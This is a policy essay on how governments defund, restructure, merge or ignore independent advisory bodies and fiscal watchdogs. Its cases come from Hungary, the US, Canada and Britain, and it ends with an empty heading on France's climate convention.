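The charge of poor service deserves more attention. In January 2011 Hungary's economy ministry published *Minefield*, which pointed out that the council had accepted the Socialists' deficit target of 3.8% of GDP for 2010 and as late as March 2010 expected only a slight overshoot. Fidesz and a group of 29 economists had warned of 7 or 8%, and the ministry argued that only its own emergency measures had prevented this. If that is right, the council made a serious mistake. But *Minefield* also shows that the International Monetary Fund, the central bank and the European Commission made much the same forecast. The government also abolished the forecasters'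 posts, when a government worried about bad forecasts would presumably have looked for better forecasters.

In *The Fiscal Council in the Hungarian Fundamental Law* (2016), Árpád Kovács, who chaired the reshaped council, gives a different explanation. He recalls a 2006 proposal to put the heads of respected institutions on the council and use their existing analysts, so that the state would not have to pay for another large team. On this view, Fidesz was returning to an older design. That explains who got the new seats, but it does not fit well with the order of events. By Kovács's own account, members of Parliament first removed the council's funding through the 2011 budget and decided to change its rules only afterwards.

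The council most likely lost its money because of its advice. Kopits has an obvious interest in this account, but the timing and size of the cut support it.

Parliament then gave the understaffed council a power that Kovács calls unprecedented internationally. Under a law passed in December 2011, Parliament could not adopt a budget unless the council agreed that it would reduce public debt as a share of GDP. The council, which got a secretariat again in 2013, never used this veto. Every budget may have met the rule, but a council that depended on borrowed analysts was poorly placed to dispute the finance ministry's figures. In August 2026 a new government, led by the Tisza party, abolished the veto. According to Portfolio's *Itt a Költségvetési Tanács ítélete a jövő évi büdzséről!* (2026), the government argued that an elected parliament should not need an unelected body's consent. The council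 still gives opinions, and that October it warned that a reserve fund in the 2027 budget, nominally one million forints but with no upper limit, could endanger the deficit target.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it, because many legislators felt outmatched by the experts in executive agencies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 reports and papers and had a budget of $21.3 million in the 1995 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, counted 190 employees. Congress capped the staff at 143, so the higher number probably includes contractors.

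House and Senate negotiators decided on 27 July 1995 to disband the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as Sternberg reported at the time in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Congress provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure, the funding stopped in February 1996, and all the staff lost their jobs. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so the law still provides for a director and a bipartisan board, though neither is in place.

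OTA's most contentious advice concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the office's study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office's work on the subject in 1988. No single report seems to have prompted OTA's closure in 1995, but these arguments had helped to convince many Republicans that the office was biased towards liberal policies.

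The case that OTA was closed over cost and poor service is much stronger than the equivalent case in Hungary. Republicans had just won both chambers and had pledged to cut legislative staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, argued that other congressional agencies could do the same work, though he admitted that OTA had done a good job. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had relayed similar doubts in 1979, and *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* traces comparable objections to the debate before the office existed. Even OTA's supporters complained that it was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had already decided the issue.

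Congress could have saved money without losing OTA's function. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of the office into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The House adopted a transfer, but a Senate committee objected that it would harm the research service, and the final act left it out. The objection was reasonable, but if cost had been the only concern, legislators could have kept a smaller OTA where it was. Closing a whole agency was a more visible way to keep a pledge, which is why the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving largely symbolic.

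OTA was small enough to close completely, one party distrusted it, and its work mattered most to a narrow group of committee leaders. Congress probably closed it for these reasons rather than over any particular piece of advice. A body in that position is vulnerable whenever a legislature needs to show that it is cutting spending.

Congress slowly recovered part of the capacity it lost when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It used the National Academies more for a while, then returned to its earlier practice. In 2001 it asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try a technology assessment, and their first one, on biometrics for border control, appeared in November 2002. GAO had produced 16 by 2019, when it opened a dedicated office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. That year the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the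 final budget included no money for it. Congress did revive the Administrative Conference of the United States, which it had defunded in the same year as OTA, but a surviving statute helps only once a majority wants to fund the body.

### Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer analyses public finances for legislators and estimates the cost of government plans. According to a 2009 committee report from the Parliament of Canada, Parliament created the post within the Library of Parliament in December 2006, and the first officer, Kevin Page, started in March 2008. The law was unclear about whether he answered to the Librarian or to the Speakers of the two chambers. This mattered because his funding came from the Library's budget.

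Page told a parliamentary committee that he had expected C$1.8 million in his first year and C$2.8 million in his second, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. During the 2008 election campaign he estimated the cost of the war in Afghanistan at up to C$18 billion, and received a reprimand, according to *Opposition parties defend Page's independence* in Maclean's. In January 2009 he emailed the three opposition leaders about significant challenges to his office's independence and resources, and Maclean's published the email in *PBOWatch* (2009). Later that year he told legislators that his budget was still C$1.8 million and that his whole team was sitting in the committee room, according to another openparliament.ca transcript.

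Although Kopits lists Canada among the countries where governments cut or threatened a watchdog's funding, Page seems to have lost an expected increase, and there is no sign that he had to dismiss anyone. The Parliamentary Librarian, William Young, insisted that there had been no cut. He told Parliament that Page had received a small increase, in line with the rest of the Library, and had to live within his means like every other head of service. Some of Young's other managers had postponed or given up projects, so his account is plausible. A reprisal is still possible, because an administrator who dislikes what a watchdog publishes can retaliate just by applying the ordinary budget rules. When a legislator asked whether the Library or the government was holding the money back, Page said he would "very much like to get a firm answer" too. Such questions are very hard to settle when a watchdog's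 money is part of another institution's budget.

*Budget for 2010 looking good* (2009), a post on the supporters' blog Support the OPBO, cited an Ottawa newspaper in reporting that Young had agreed to request the full C$2.8 million for 2010 after about a year of public argument. The opposition parties had promised to defend Page, and their support mattered because the Conservatives lacked a majority. In 2017, under a Liberal government, Parliament separated the office from the Library and made its head an independent officer with a seven-year term. The officer's budget request now goes to the two Speakers. Parliament can still refuse it, but the Librarian can no longer divert the money to other services.

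### What the rules now require

Fiscal institutions have unusually detailed rules about their funding. The main international standard is a set of 22 principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD says an institution's resources should match its mandate, and that governments should publish its budget and treat it like the budgets of other independent bodies, such as audit offices. It adds that multi-year funding commitments can further increase independence. These principles are recommendations, so governments are not legally required to follow them.

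In 2022 the OECD found that countries had applied the principles widely, but they seem to have been less thorough about money. According to Nicol, in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, fewer than half of the parliamentary budget offices in OECD countries had their own budget line in 2020, and even fewer had funding for several years. Finance ministries often had a key role in approving the funds. Hiring can be a weak point even when the money is secure. Commenting on a bill for Northern Ireland's fiscal council, the OECD (2025) wanted the law to require specific qualifications and transparent recruitment, to ensure that the council's staff were competent and impartial.

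Kopits thought in 2011 that probably only minimum standards from the EU could have saved his council in Hungary, and the directive then under discussion contained none. The EU has since adopted some that are legally binding. A 2013 regulation requires euro-area countries to give their fiscal bodies adequate resources. A 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by the end of 2025, requires resources that are both adequate and stable. Neither law sets an amount. Enforcement through the European Commission and the courts can take years, and the Hungarian council lost its money and staff in less than two months.

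There is little evidence that such rules work. The OECD's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) lists studies that link fiscal institutions to more accurate government forecasts and better compliance with budget rules, but those results do not show which funding arrangements protect an institution. Kopits also warned that even the link to better forecasts and compliance is hard to prove, because a government that already wants fiscal discipline is more likely to create a watchdog.

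The three cases suggest that moving the budget decision from a ministry to parliament helps only if the government cannot count on parliament's votes, as was the case in Canada in 2009. In both Hungary and the United States, the legislature made the cuts. This seems to be a problem for the usual advice. IDI's *Principles of SAI Independence*, guidance for national audit offices, recommends that the legislature or another independent body set an audit office's budget, to keep ministers from controlling it.

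A founder can at least make budget cuts slower and more visible. The body can have its own budget line and publish its request, so that anyone can compare it with what the body received. Where the constitution allows, the statute can also provide that last year's budget continues unless the legislature votes separately to change it. A majority could still repeal that provision, but it would have to do so openly.

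Chronic underfunding is harder to prevent. According to the Joint Vienna Institute's *Independent Fiscal Councils*, fiscal institutions are often short of money and can use a government's request for extra work to negotiate for more staff. This can benefit both sides, but a body that can grow only by accepting new tasks from government may gradually lose control over what it studies.

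## Fixing the remit, name and official status

Extra tasks change a body's work only gradually. A government that wants faster change can move the body into a different official category, alter its legal powers or merge it with related bodies. It can also leave the body as it is and get advice elsewhere. These changes are much harder to notice than a closure, because a committee of some kind usually still exists afterwards, with members and a website.

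### British advisers moved inside their departments

By the end of 2013, the British reforms that ended the hazardous substances committee had removed 283 public bodies through abolition or merger, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on public bodies reform* (2014). Many scientific committees were advisory non-departmental public bodies, which a department sets up and funds but which are officially outside it. The government proposed turning dozens of them into committees of experts inside the department.

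*Public Bodies Reform – Proposals for Change* (2011), a government list deposited in Parliament, names the bodies. Those at the environment department, Defra, included the committees on pesticides, pesticide residues, veterinary residues, packaging and air quality, along with the Farm Animal Welfare Council. Those at the health department included the committees on vaccination, nutrition, hepatitis, dangerous pathogens, the medical effects of air pollution, and chemicals that may cause cancer or mutations. Between 2012 and 2013, the number of arm's-length advisory bodies fell from 30 to 8 at the health department and from 24 to 6 at Defra, according to the Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017).

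The same review sets out the rules for each category.

| | Arm's-length advisory body | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Usually by the minister, under the principles of the Commissioner for Public Appointments | By the minister or by officials, with the details agreed case by case |
| Reviews | Part of a government-wide programme | Recommended, but left to the department |
| Central reporting | Yearly data return to the Cabinet Office | None, and no central list of committees |
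| Lifespan | At least three years | Any length |

The converted committees lost less than the table suggests. They were still supposed to follow the commissioner's principles. They had never produced their own accounts, and the department had always funded them and usually provided their secretariat.

Defra said the change would improve transparency and accountability and make its advice easier to coordinate. Its claim about transparency now looks weak, because the Cabinet Office found seven years later that too much of the advisory system was hidden from public view, partly because nobody kept a list of expert committees. But the arm's-length bodies were not very open either. About half published no easily accessible register of members' interests, and just under half published no easily accessible minutes.

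It is harder to say whether the advisers became less independent. The Cabinet Office found no evidence that either category stopped a body from acting independently, and chairs of converted committees reported little change. Academics who studied the question for the government in 2015 heard similar accounts, but some chairs thought it had become harder to keep ministers' attention, partly because departments had no formal duty to consult them. This evidence is fairly weak. The Cabinet Office team that carried out the review was also running the policy of reducing the number of public bodies, and it relied mostly on what chairs and departments told it, without examining each body in detail.

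The review still considered arm's-length status useful for bodies that scrutinise particular government decisions and that Parliament relies on. This is roughly the distinction between a watchdog and an adviser, and it seems right. In 2010 the government had kept the Climate Change Committee at arm's length because the committee needed to act independently. The weakness is that departments make the first assessment of their own bodies, and a department may well consider a body a friendly adviser when an outsider would consider it a critic.

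### More power and more control in the United States

A change in an advisory body's legal power can do more damage than a change in its category, even if it looks like a promotion. The US health department created the Preventive Services Task Force in 1984 to judge which screenings, counselling and preventive medicines doctors should offer, and Congress wrote it into law in 1999. Its 16 unpaid members serve staggered four-year terms and grade each service by how much good it does and how certain the evidence is. These grades were only advisory for the task force's first 26 years.

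In 2010 the Affordable Care Act required most private health plans to cover any service given an A or B grade by the US Preventive Services Task Force, at no charge to the patient. More than 40 services have qualified, including screening for several cancers and nicotine patches for smokers trying to quit. Congress apparently expected this to attract political interest, because the same act says that the task force's members must be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure".

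Some individuals and small businesses that objected to the coverage rules sued. They argued that people with this much power needed nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate, which no Task Force member had. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution has special rules for appointing "officers", the people who exercise the federal government's legal authority. The government first argued that Task Force members were mere employees whose grades the law happened to make binding, but it dropped this on appeal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision*.
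2. Principal officers need Senate confirmation. Congress can let the head of a department appoint inferior officers, whose work someone confirmed by the Senate must direct and supervise.
3. The health secretary supervises the members partly by being able to dismiss them at will. No statute restricts dismissal. The word "independent" does not restrict it either, because Congress has to use "very clear and explicit language" to protect an officer's job.
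4. The secretary can also block a grade. At least a year must pass before a new A or B grade binds insurers, and during that year the secretary can stop it from taking effect. He cannot order the Task Force to award one.
5. The members are therefore inferior officers. The Court read earlier laws as letting the secretary appoint them, so their appointments were valid.

The Court read "independent" to mean mainly that members should not be unduly influenced by their own universities, hospitals and professional associations. On that reading, the clause protects the Task Force from special interests but offers very little protection from the minister who appoints it.

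While the Task Force's grades were only advice, it had little constitutional importance who supervised its members. Once the grades bound insurers, either the members had to answer to a senior official or their appointments were invalid. The American Public Health Association and a large breast cancer charity backed the government in court because a loss would have threatened free screening, even though the government was arguing that a politician controlled the panel. The Biden administration had argued the same. In June 2023, while the case was on appeal, its health secretary also took over the appointments from the director of the research agency that houses the Task Force. This change protected the panel's decisions in court but gave the next secretary more control over its members.

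Besides the new power, another cause was that the law had never restricted dismissal. Someone could probably have sacked the members before 2010 too, but had much less reason to. Congress could perhaps have given them more protection without making their appointments invalid. The Court noted that the patent judges in its 2021 *Arthrex* decision were inferior officers, even though the government could dismiss them only for cause, because a superior could review their decisions. A similar limit on dismissal might have worked for the Task Force, although the present Court might not welcome it. Congress instead used the word "independent", which turned out to have very little legal force.

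The Court also remarked that the Task Force had "ceased to be an advisory committee in 2010". The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers only bodies that mainly give advice, so its rules on balance and open meetings may no longer apply to a panel that gains binding power. In February 2026, Murphy, the judge in the vaccine case, asked both sides whether the Act still applied to the vaccine committee, since its recommendations also lead to insurance coverage. He applied the Act in his March ruling, but a similar lawsuit over the balance of the Task Force would probably be harder to win.

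#### The Task Force since the ruling

The Task Force normally meets three times a year but has not met since March 2025, according to the opinion article *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026). The health department cancelled the July 2025 meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and the department postponed the March 2026 meeting without explanation. The Task Force issued fewer recommendations in 2025 and did not publish its legally required report to Congress on gaps in the evidence, according to AJMC (2026), a journal for health insurers and clinicians.

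By May 2026 half the seats were empty, as Luhby reported in *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul* (2026). That month Kennedy, the health secretary, dismissed the Task Force's two leaders, John Wong and Esa Davis. Leaders usually help vet new applicants, and the department was about to begin vetting, according to Axios' *Kennedy fires heads of task force that sets insurance coverage rules* (2026). The dismissal letters said the aim was to avoid uncertainty about whether the Task Force's future actions would be valid, according to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. fires two leaders of major US health task force* (2026). Less than a year earlier, however, the Supreme Court had upheld the secretary's power to appoint members, so the explanation is hard to follow unless these two appointments had some separate defect.

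Kennedy filled eight of the Task Force's 16 seats at once in September. Terms are staggered, so about four seats should open each year, but a secretary who leaves them empty for long enough can choose half the panel at once. Seventeen senators complained that the nomination period had shrunk from about a year to a month. They also noted that the agency that runs the Task Force's evidence reviews had lost about 80% of its staff, so even excellent new members will have much less help.

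The new members include radiologists, gastroenterologists and cardiologists, whereas the Task Force has traditionally consisted mostly of primary care doctors. *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force* (Stein, 2026) reports critics' view that specialists tend to recommend too much screening, which leads to false alarms and risky follow-up procedures. The Task Force could already consult specialists, who know the tests better, as outside advisers. When Kennedy announced the appointments, the department had released no information about the new members' financial interests. If the critics are right, a less independent panel may lead to more free screening, which many patients will probably see as an improvement.

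Refusing binding power does not reliably protect a body. The vaccine committee's recommendations need the CDC director's approval before they take effect, and Kennedy removed its members anyway. Both panels' decisions affect how much insurers spend. Any body with that much influence needs explicit protection against dismissal, whether or not the law calls its decisions advice.

### Six energy panels merged into one

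In August 2025, the US Department of Energy closed six advisory panels and replaced them with a single Office of Science Advisory Committee. Each panel had covered a field such as high-energy physics, scientific computing, or biological and environmental research.

Juan Meza, an applied mathematician who sat on the computing panel, worried about losing specific expertise. An analysis republished by Scientific American quotes him as saying that the new members would probably have only "passing knowledge" of some of the areas they advised on. He also served on a National Science Foundation committee that told the agency researchers were concerned about a lack of support for mid-sized laboratories, and in 2016 the agency created a funding programme for them. A general committee might have missed the problem, since people outside a field seldom know which of its facilities are short of money.

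Persis Drell, a Stanford physicist who chairs the new committee, said she understood the concerns and wanted to reassure scientists that the committee was listening. She gave the committee two goals, a strong foundation of basic science and progress on the administration's strategic priorities. Her answer is gracious but doesn't really address Meza's question about what the members know. The second goal also makes the committee more of an adviser than a critic.

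There is still a decent argument for a merger. Six specialist panels will each tend to ask for more money for their own field, so a department that has to choose between fields may get more help from one committee that covers them all. The committee's first tasks, set at its opening meeting in late March 2026, spanned several fields. The department asked it to study priorities for artificial intelligence, quantum science and the department's research facilities.

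Specialist subcommittees could restore much of the lost knowledge, but they can work in private, so the public would lose access to meetings the old panels had to hold openly. Anyone judging a merger should check whether each former panel's subject still has someone qualified to speak for it in public.

### A private group on climate science

In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five outside researchers to review climate science. All five had challenged the scientific consensus. The department did not announce the group, which met in private. The group's report disputed the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Many climate scientists regard that finding as well established.

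A parallel body like this leaves the official advisers' charters and budgets untouched but makes the advisers much easier to ignore. The minister can cite experts who told him what he hoped to hear, and most people will not know how he chose them. Tony Abbott probably had a similar reason for getting advice on Australia's climate target from his own department in 2015.

A minister should be free to listen to dissenters, and an official panel can become complacent if nobody challenges it. The law already allowed Wright to consult dissenters openly, by setting up a chartered committee that included the five alongside scientists who disagreed with them. The Act's exemption for individual advice does not seem to apply, because the five produced a joint report.

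The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, both advocacy groups, sued over the department's failure to follow the Act. During the case the department released emails in which its internal reviewers had called the findings "misleading" and "factually incorrect" before publication. A court ruled for the two groups in January 2026. By then the report had been public for months, so the ruling could not prevent the report's early influence, but the lawsuit revealed criticism that an open process would probably have exposed at the start.

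Phil Duffy, a physicist who worked in the Biden White House, contrasted the report with the National Climate Assessments, whose authors came from all 50 states and whose drafts went through several rounds of public comment and review by federal experts. That process is slow and doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it makes it much harder for one minister to determine the answer by choosing five people.

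### What the charter should fix

The Cabinet Office called a clear remit one of the most important signs of an advisory body's independence, since it protects the body from requests outside its competence and gives later reviewers a standard for judging it. A charter that only names a broad field leaves most of the important questions unanswered.

**Subjects.** The charter should list the subjects the body must monitor, including those a future government is most likely to want dropped. If the government later merges the body with others, the list shows which subjects the successor has to cover. The body's name should match these subjects, because a new name can signal a narrower purpose, as it arguably did when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

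**Own-initiative power.** In July 1979 the British government announced two animal welfare bodies with very different powers to choose their work, according to Hansard (1979). The new Farm Animal Welfare Council was to "keep under review" the welfare of farm animals, and the minister later confirmed in Hansard's *Animal Welfare* that it could consider any matter within its remit. The Advisory Committee on Animal Experiments could consider only what the home secretary referred to it. It could suggest subjects, but the home secretary could decline to refer them, so the committee might never examine the most important question, however well it handled the others.

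**Reporting line.** The charter should name the office that receives the advice, the one that appoints the members and the one that supervises the staff. The law governing the Task Force said only that an agency director would "convene" it. The Supreme Court had to read that word together with a 1966 reorganisation plan to conclude that the secretary could appoint the members.

**Amendment.** If a minister can rewrite a body's charter alone, the charter cannot protect the body from a minister who dislikes its advice, as the rewriting of the vaccine committee's charter showed. The legislature should have to approve changes to a watchdog's remit. For an ordinary adviser, it may be enough to require the minister to publish the proposed wording, with reasons, a few months before it takes effect. The Cabinet Office recommended that departments reconsider a body's function openly and separately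 from any review of its category. Otherwise, a change that officials describe as administrative can narrow the remit.

### Comparing successive charters

Small changes to a charter are easy to miss individually, so it helps to compare all the versions. The Farm Animal Welfare Council, one of the bodies Defra reclassified, is a good example because its terms of reference go back to 1979.

The council became the Farm Animal Welfare Committee in 2011. Its *Annual Review 2012-2013* reports that a "closer working arrangement" with government had begun and that the committee agreed its work plan with Defra and the Scottish and Welsh administrations. It later became the Animal Welfare Committee. Defra's *Animal Sentience Committee Draft Terms of Reference*, written in 2021 for a different body, describes the Animal Welfare Committee as issuing advice "as requested" by the three governments. The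 Animal Welfare Committee now publishes wider terms that also cover pets and wild animals.

| Date | Name | What the text says about its work |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Farm Animal Welfare Council | Keep farm animal welfare under review and advise on any necessary legislative or other changes |
| 2012–13 | Farm Animal Welfare Committee | Provide advice on the same subjects, under a work plan agreed with government |
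| 2021 | Animal Welfare Committee | Issue advice as requested, in Defra's summary |
| 2026 | Animal Welfare Committee | Provide advice on farmed, companion and wild animals, and on other matters "considered necessary" |

The list of subjects is longer, but the current terms no longer include the duty to keep them under review or the explicit reference to legislation. They also do not specify who decides which other matters are necessary. If the department decides, the committee has less freedom than the council had.

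This comparison cannot show whether the committee lost its independence in practice. In 2013 its subcommittees were still looking for new problems, and it published its advice independently. It has since written opinions on gassing pigs with carbon dioxide and on the sourcing of fur, both somewhat uncomfortable subjects for a government. The 2021 description may also just be careless drafting. The next step would be to find out who proposed each recent subject and whether the governments turned down any that the committee wanted to study.

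Anyone who joins an advisory body should save a dated copy of its charter, since departments often update web pages without keeping the old text visible. Changes are easier to follow in American committees because most need a new charter every two years. Members should first check the wording that defines the body's task, since replacing "review" with "respond" can matter more than a new name. They should check a work plan just as carefully if government has to agree to it, because it can narrow the body's work without any change to the charter.

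## Publishing advice and making government answer it

Publishing an advisory body's advice lets outsiders judge it. Publication also makes it much harder for a minister to ignore the advice unnoticed, or to claim that it supported a decision the advisers opposed, especially if the government has a duty to respond.

### Who controls the text

If the body owns its report, the chair approves the final wording and chooses the publication date. If the department owns it, officials can delay the report and soften its summary, which is all that many people will read.

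Officials have good reason to see a draft, because they often spot mistakes that outsiders miss, such as a spending figure that is a year out of date. A charter can give them two weeks to send factual corrections in writing, then let the body publish whether or not it accepts the corrections. Requiring the department's agreement to publish is much riskier, because officials can delay for months without ever refusing. A habit of publishing is also a weak safeguard, because a government can stop, as the United States has with its evaluations of AI models.

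Founders also have to decide whether members may publish a dissent. Members who must agree unanimously tend to write only what the most cautious of them will accept, which may be why the National Academy's wildlife committee wrote so blandly about pesticides. If the minority can publish its own view, the majority can be blunter. A minister can then quote the minority as an excuse for doing nothing, but the public will at least know how many members were on each side.

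Opening meetings to the public achieves little if members settle everything beforehand. In 2020 GAO recommended that the US tax agency require two of its advisory committees to decide on their recommendations in open meetings. The agency opened the committees' meetings to the public the following spring.

### The fall in open meetings in the United States

In the United States, advisory committees must meet in public, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and personal information. The number of open meetings fell sharply in 2025 compared with the average for the previous ten years, according to a *Nature* analysis republished by Scientific American. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, covers the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the health department.

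| Measure | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open committee meetings, health department | 255 a year | 91 |
| Open meetings as a share of closed ones, health department | Over 9% | 4% |
| All committee meetings, NASA | 35 a year | 10 |
| Days of committee meetings, FDA | 41 (in 2024) | 15 |

Most of the health department's closed meetings are held to review grant applications, which is confidential work under any government. The ratios imply roughly 2,800 closed meetings a year before 2025 and about 2,300 in 2025. Closed meetings fell by around a fifth while open ones fell by almost two-thirds, so a general drop in activity can't explain most of the decline in open meetings.

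*Nature* interpreted the falling ratio as a shift towards closed meetings even outside grant review. That may be right, but the ratio would also fall if the department had shut or stopped convening committees that used to meet in public, and it closed dozens of committees that year. The government shutdown that autumn also accounts for some of the missing meetings. The figures show that the public could watch far fewer discussions, but not that the same discussions moved to closed meetings or that the department's decisions got worse.

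NASA's figure counts open and closed meetings together, so it measures how much the agency used its committees and does not directly measure secrecy. Nicola Fox, who runs NASA's science programmes, denied that the agency was getting less advice, and pointed to the National Academies' committees, which survey scientists' priorities for each decade. Those surveys are useful but slow. NASA's astrophysics committee, now closed, could comment on a budget dispute while it was still going on, and advised the agency against cutting missions such as the Hubble telescope until it had consulted more widely.

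The move away from public advice also began before the current administration. Federal agencies closed 71.1% of committee meetings in fiscal year 2014, the highest share in the period that congressional researchers examined, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015). The FDA consulted its committees on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, according to a study that Public Citizen cites. At the Transportation Department, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees* describes a trend towards closed meetings that began under Trump in 2019 and continued under Biden. Based on the 2025 figures, this trend seems to have accelerated steeply.

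### Britain's Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Committee has much stronger rules on publication. Under section 36 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the committee itself must lay an annual report before Parliament on whether the government is on course to meet its carbon budgets. No department has to approve the report. The committee also posts many of its letters to ministers on its website.

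The Climate Change Committee's latest report, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), opens its summary with the criticism that the government is not cutting emissions fast enough. It was published on 24 June 2026, the day Parliament was due to vote on the seventh carbon budget, so legislators had the criticism when it was most useful.

#### The duty to respond

The minister must then lay before Parliament a response to the points the committee raised. *The Committee on Climate Change*, the relevant part of the act, sets a deadline of 15 October. The minister can extend it by an order that stands unless Parliament votes against it. *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) moved that year's deadline to 31 October. Ministers moved the 2024 deadline to 19 December, according to NQA, a certification company. The House of Commons ordered the printing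 of the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) on 29 October. These delays are fairly harmless. The 2024 extension followed a change of government in July, and a minister who wants more time has to ask for it in public.

The law requires the government to respond, but it cannot ensure that the response is a good one. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the research by Dudley and colleagues, reports that between 2009 and 2020 the government rejected 47% of the committee's recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to another 31%. A non-committal answer is arguably worse than a rejection, because it gives critics no decision to challenge and no reasons to examine.

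Even a poor reply gives others something to criticise. In the Climate Change Committee's *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019), its chief executive, Chris Stark, described the government's response as "a plan for a plan". Parliament's committees also use the reports. One questioned Stark's successor about the 2026 report in September, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). In November the ESNZ Committee, which covers energy and net zero, said failures to act on the advice were damaging Britain's credibility abroad.

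#### How often governments follow the advice

Governments have closely followed the committee's advice on the size of the carbon budgets. The fifth and sixth match that advice, according to the UK Government's *Carbon budgets*. The Climate Change Committee's *Response to the Government's Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026) records that in June 2026 ministers also accepted its figure for the seventh, a cut of about 87% by 2038–42.

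They have been much slower to adopt the policies needed to stay within those budgets. In 2026 the committee assessed the government's progress on its 43 priority recommendations from the year before. It found good progress on eight, moderate progress on 13, some but insufficient progress on 17 and none on four, and thought it too early to judge the last one. The committee is marking the response to its own advice, but it publishes the reasons for each score and says it welcomes different policies that would cut emissions by as much.

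The gap makes sense because a government that accepts a limit for 2040 leaves most of the cost to its successors, while a government that makes electricity cheaper this year has to find the money now. Anyone citing the committee as proof that independent advice works should say whether they mean advice on future limits or advice that requires spending now.

Acceptance rates are also a risky goal for an advisory body. CAST found that the government was more likely to accept recommendations that had no quantitative targets. The committee could therefore probably raise its acceptance rate by leaving out the numbers, but that would make it harder to check whether ministers had done what they agreed to do.

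#### The committee's advice in court

No court can order a minister to follow the committee's advice. But the act also requires ministers to prepare policies that will meet the carbon budgets and to explain those policies to Parliament. Campaigners can sue over these duties and use the committee's published work as evidence.

In July 2022 the High Court ruled on claims by Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project against the government's net zero strategy. The policies that officials could quantify covered only about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, and the strategy did not tell Parliament this. The judge, David Holgate, found that the minister had not considered everything the law required him to. He ordered the government to give Parliament a revised analysis by the end of March 2023, according to Linklaters' *High Court rules on whether policies in the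 government's Net Zero Strategy*.

An advisory body that publishes its views should expect ministers to quote the favourable parts. After Holgate gave weight to the committee's advice, the government was asked in Parliament whether the minister would now follow the committee's guidance on carbon budgets. The government replied that ministers always considered the advice carefully, then quoted the committee's praise for the strategy that Holgate had just found inadequate (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*).

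Friends of the Earth also challenged the revised plan. Lord Deben, a Conservative peer and former chair of the committee, gave a witness statement supporting the challenge, according to Friends of the Earth's *Legal briefing on our challenge to government's climate plan*. The High Court ruled against the government again in May 2024, and a new government published a replacement plan in October 2025. Courts can make a government show its calculations, but they are a slow way to change policy. The two cases took more than three years to produce the replacement plan, which the committee still thinks falls short of Britain's 2030 target.

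#### Proposals to repeal the act

Almost every MP who voted on the Climate Change Act in 2008 supported it, but that consensus has gone. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal it if it won a majority (Ward, 2025, in a critical reply, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Reform UK has listed "the net-zero order" among 25 laws it would repeal immediately on taking office (Lynch, *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws as start to bonfire*).

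Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to propose repeal in the House of Commons on 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). The motion would have abolished the committee along with the act, but the Conservatives dropped it the night before. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, Heylings thought the reason might be procedural, since only backbenchers can use this kind of motion and Bowie had just become his party's energy spokesman. Heylings is a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes repeal, but the explanation is plausible, and it gives the committee's supporters little reassurance.

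The best argument for abolishing the committee is still the one about accountability. Hewson adds that departments should be able to gather and assess their own evidence. But without the committee, ministers would be the main official judges of their own progress, and the two court cases suggest that departments do not always volunteer figures that reflect badly on them.

Repealing the act would remove the committee, its annual report and the government's duty to reply, because the act establishes all three. Scottish ministers have a separate duty to respond under a 2009 Scottish law, but they would need to find another adviser. The act is safe for now because the governing party supports it, but the next general election, due by 2029, could change that.

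### France's Citizens' Convention for Climate

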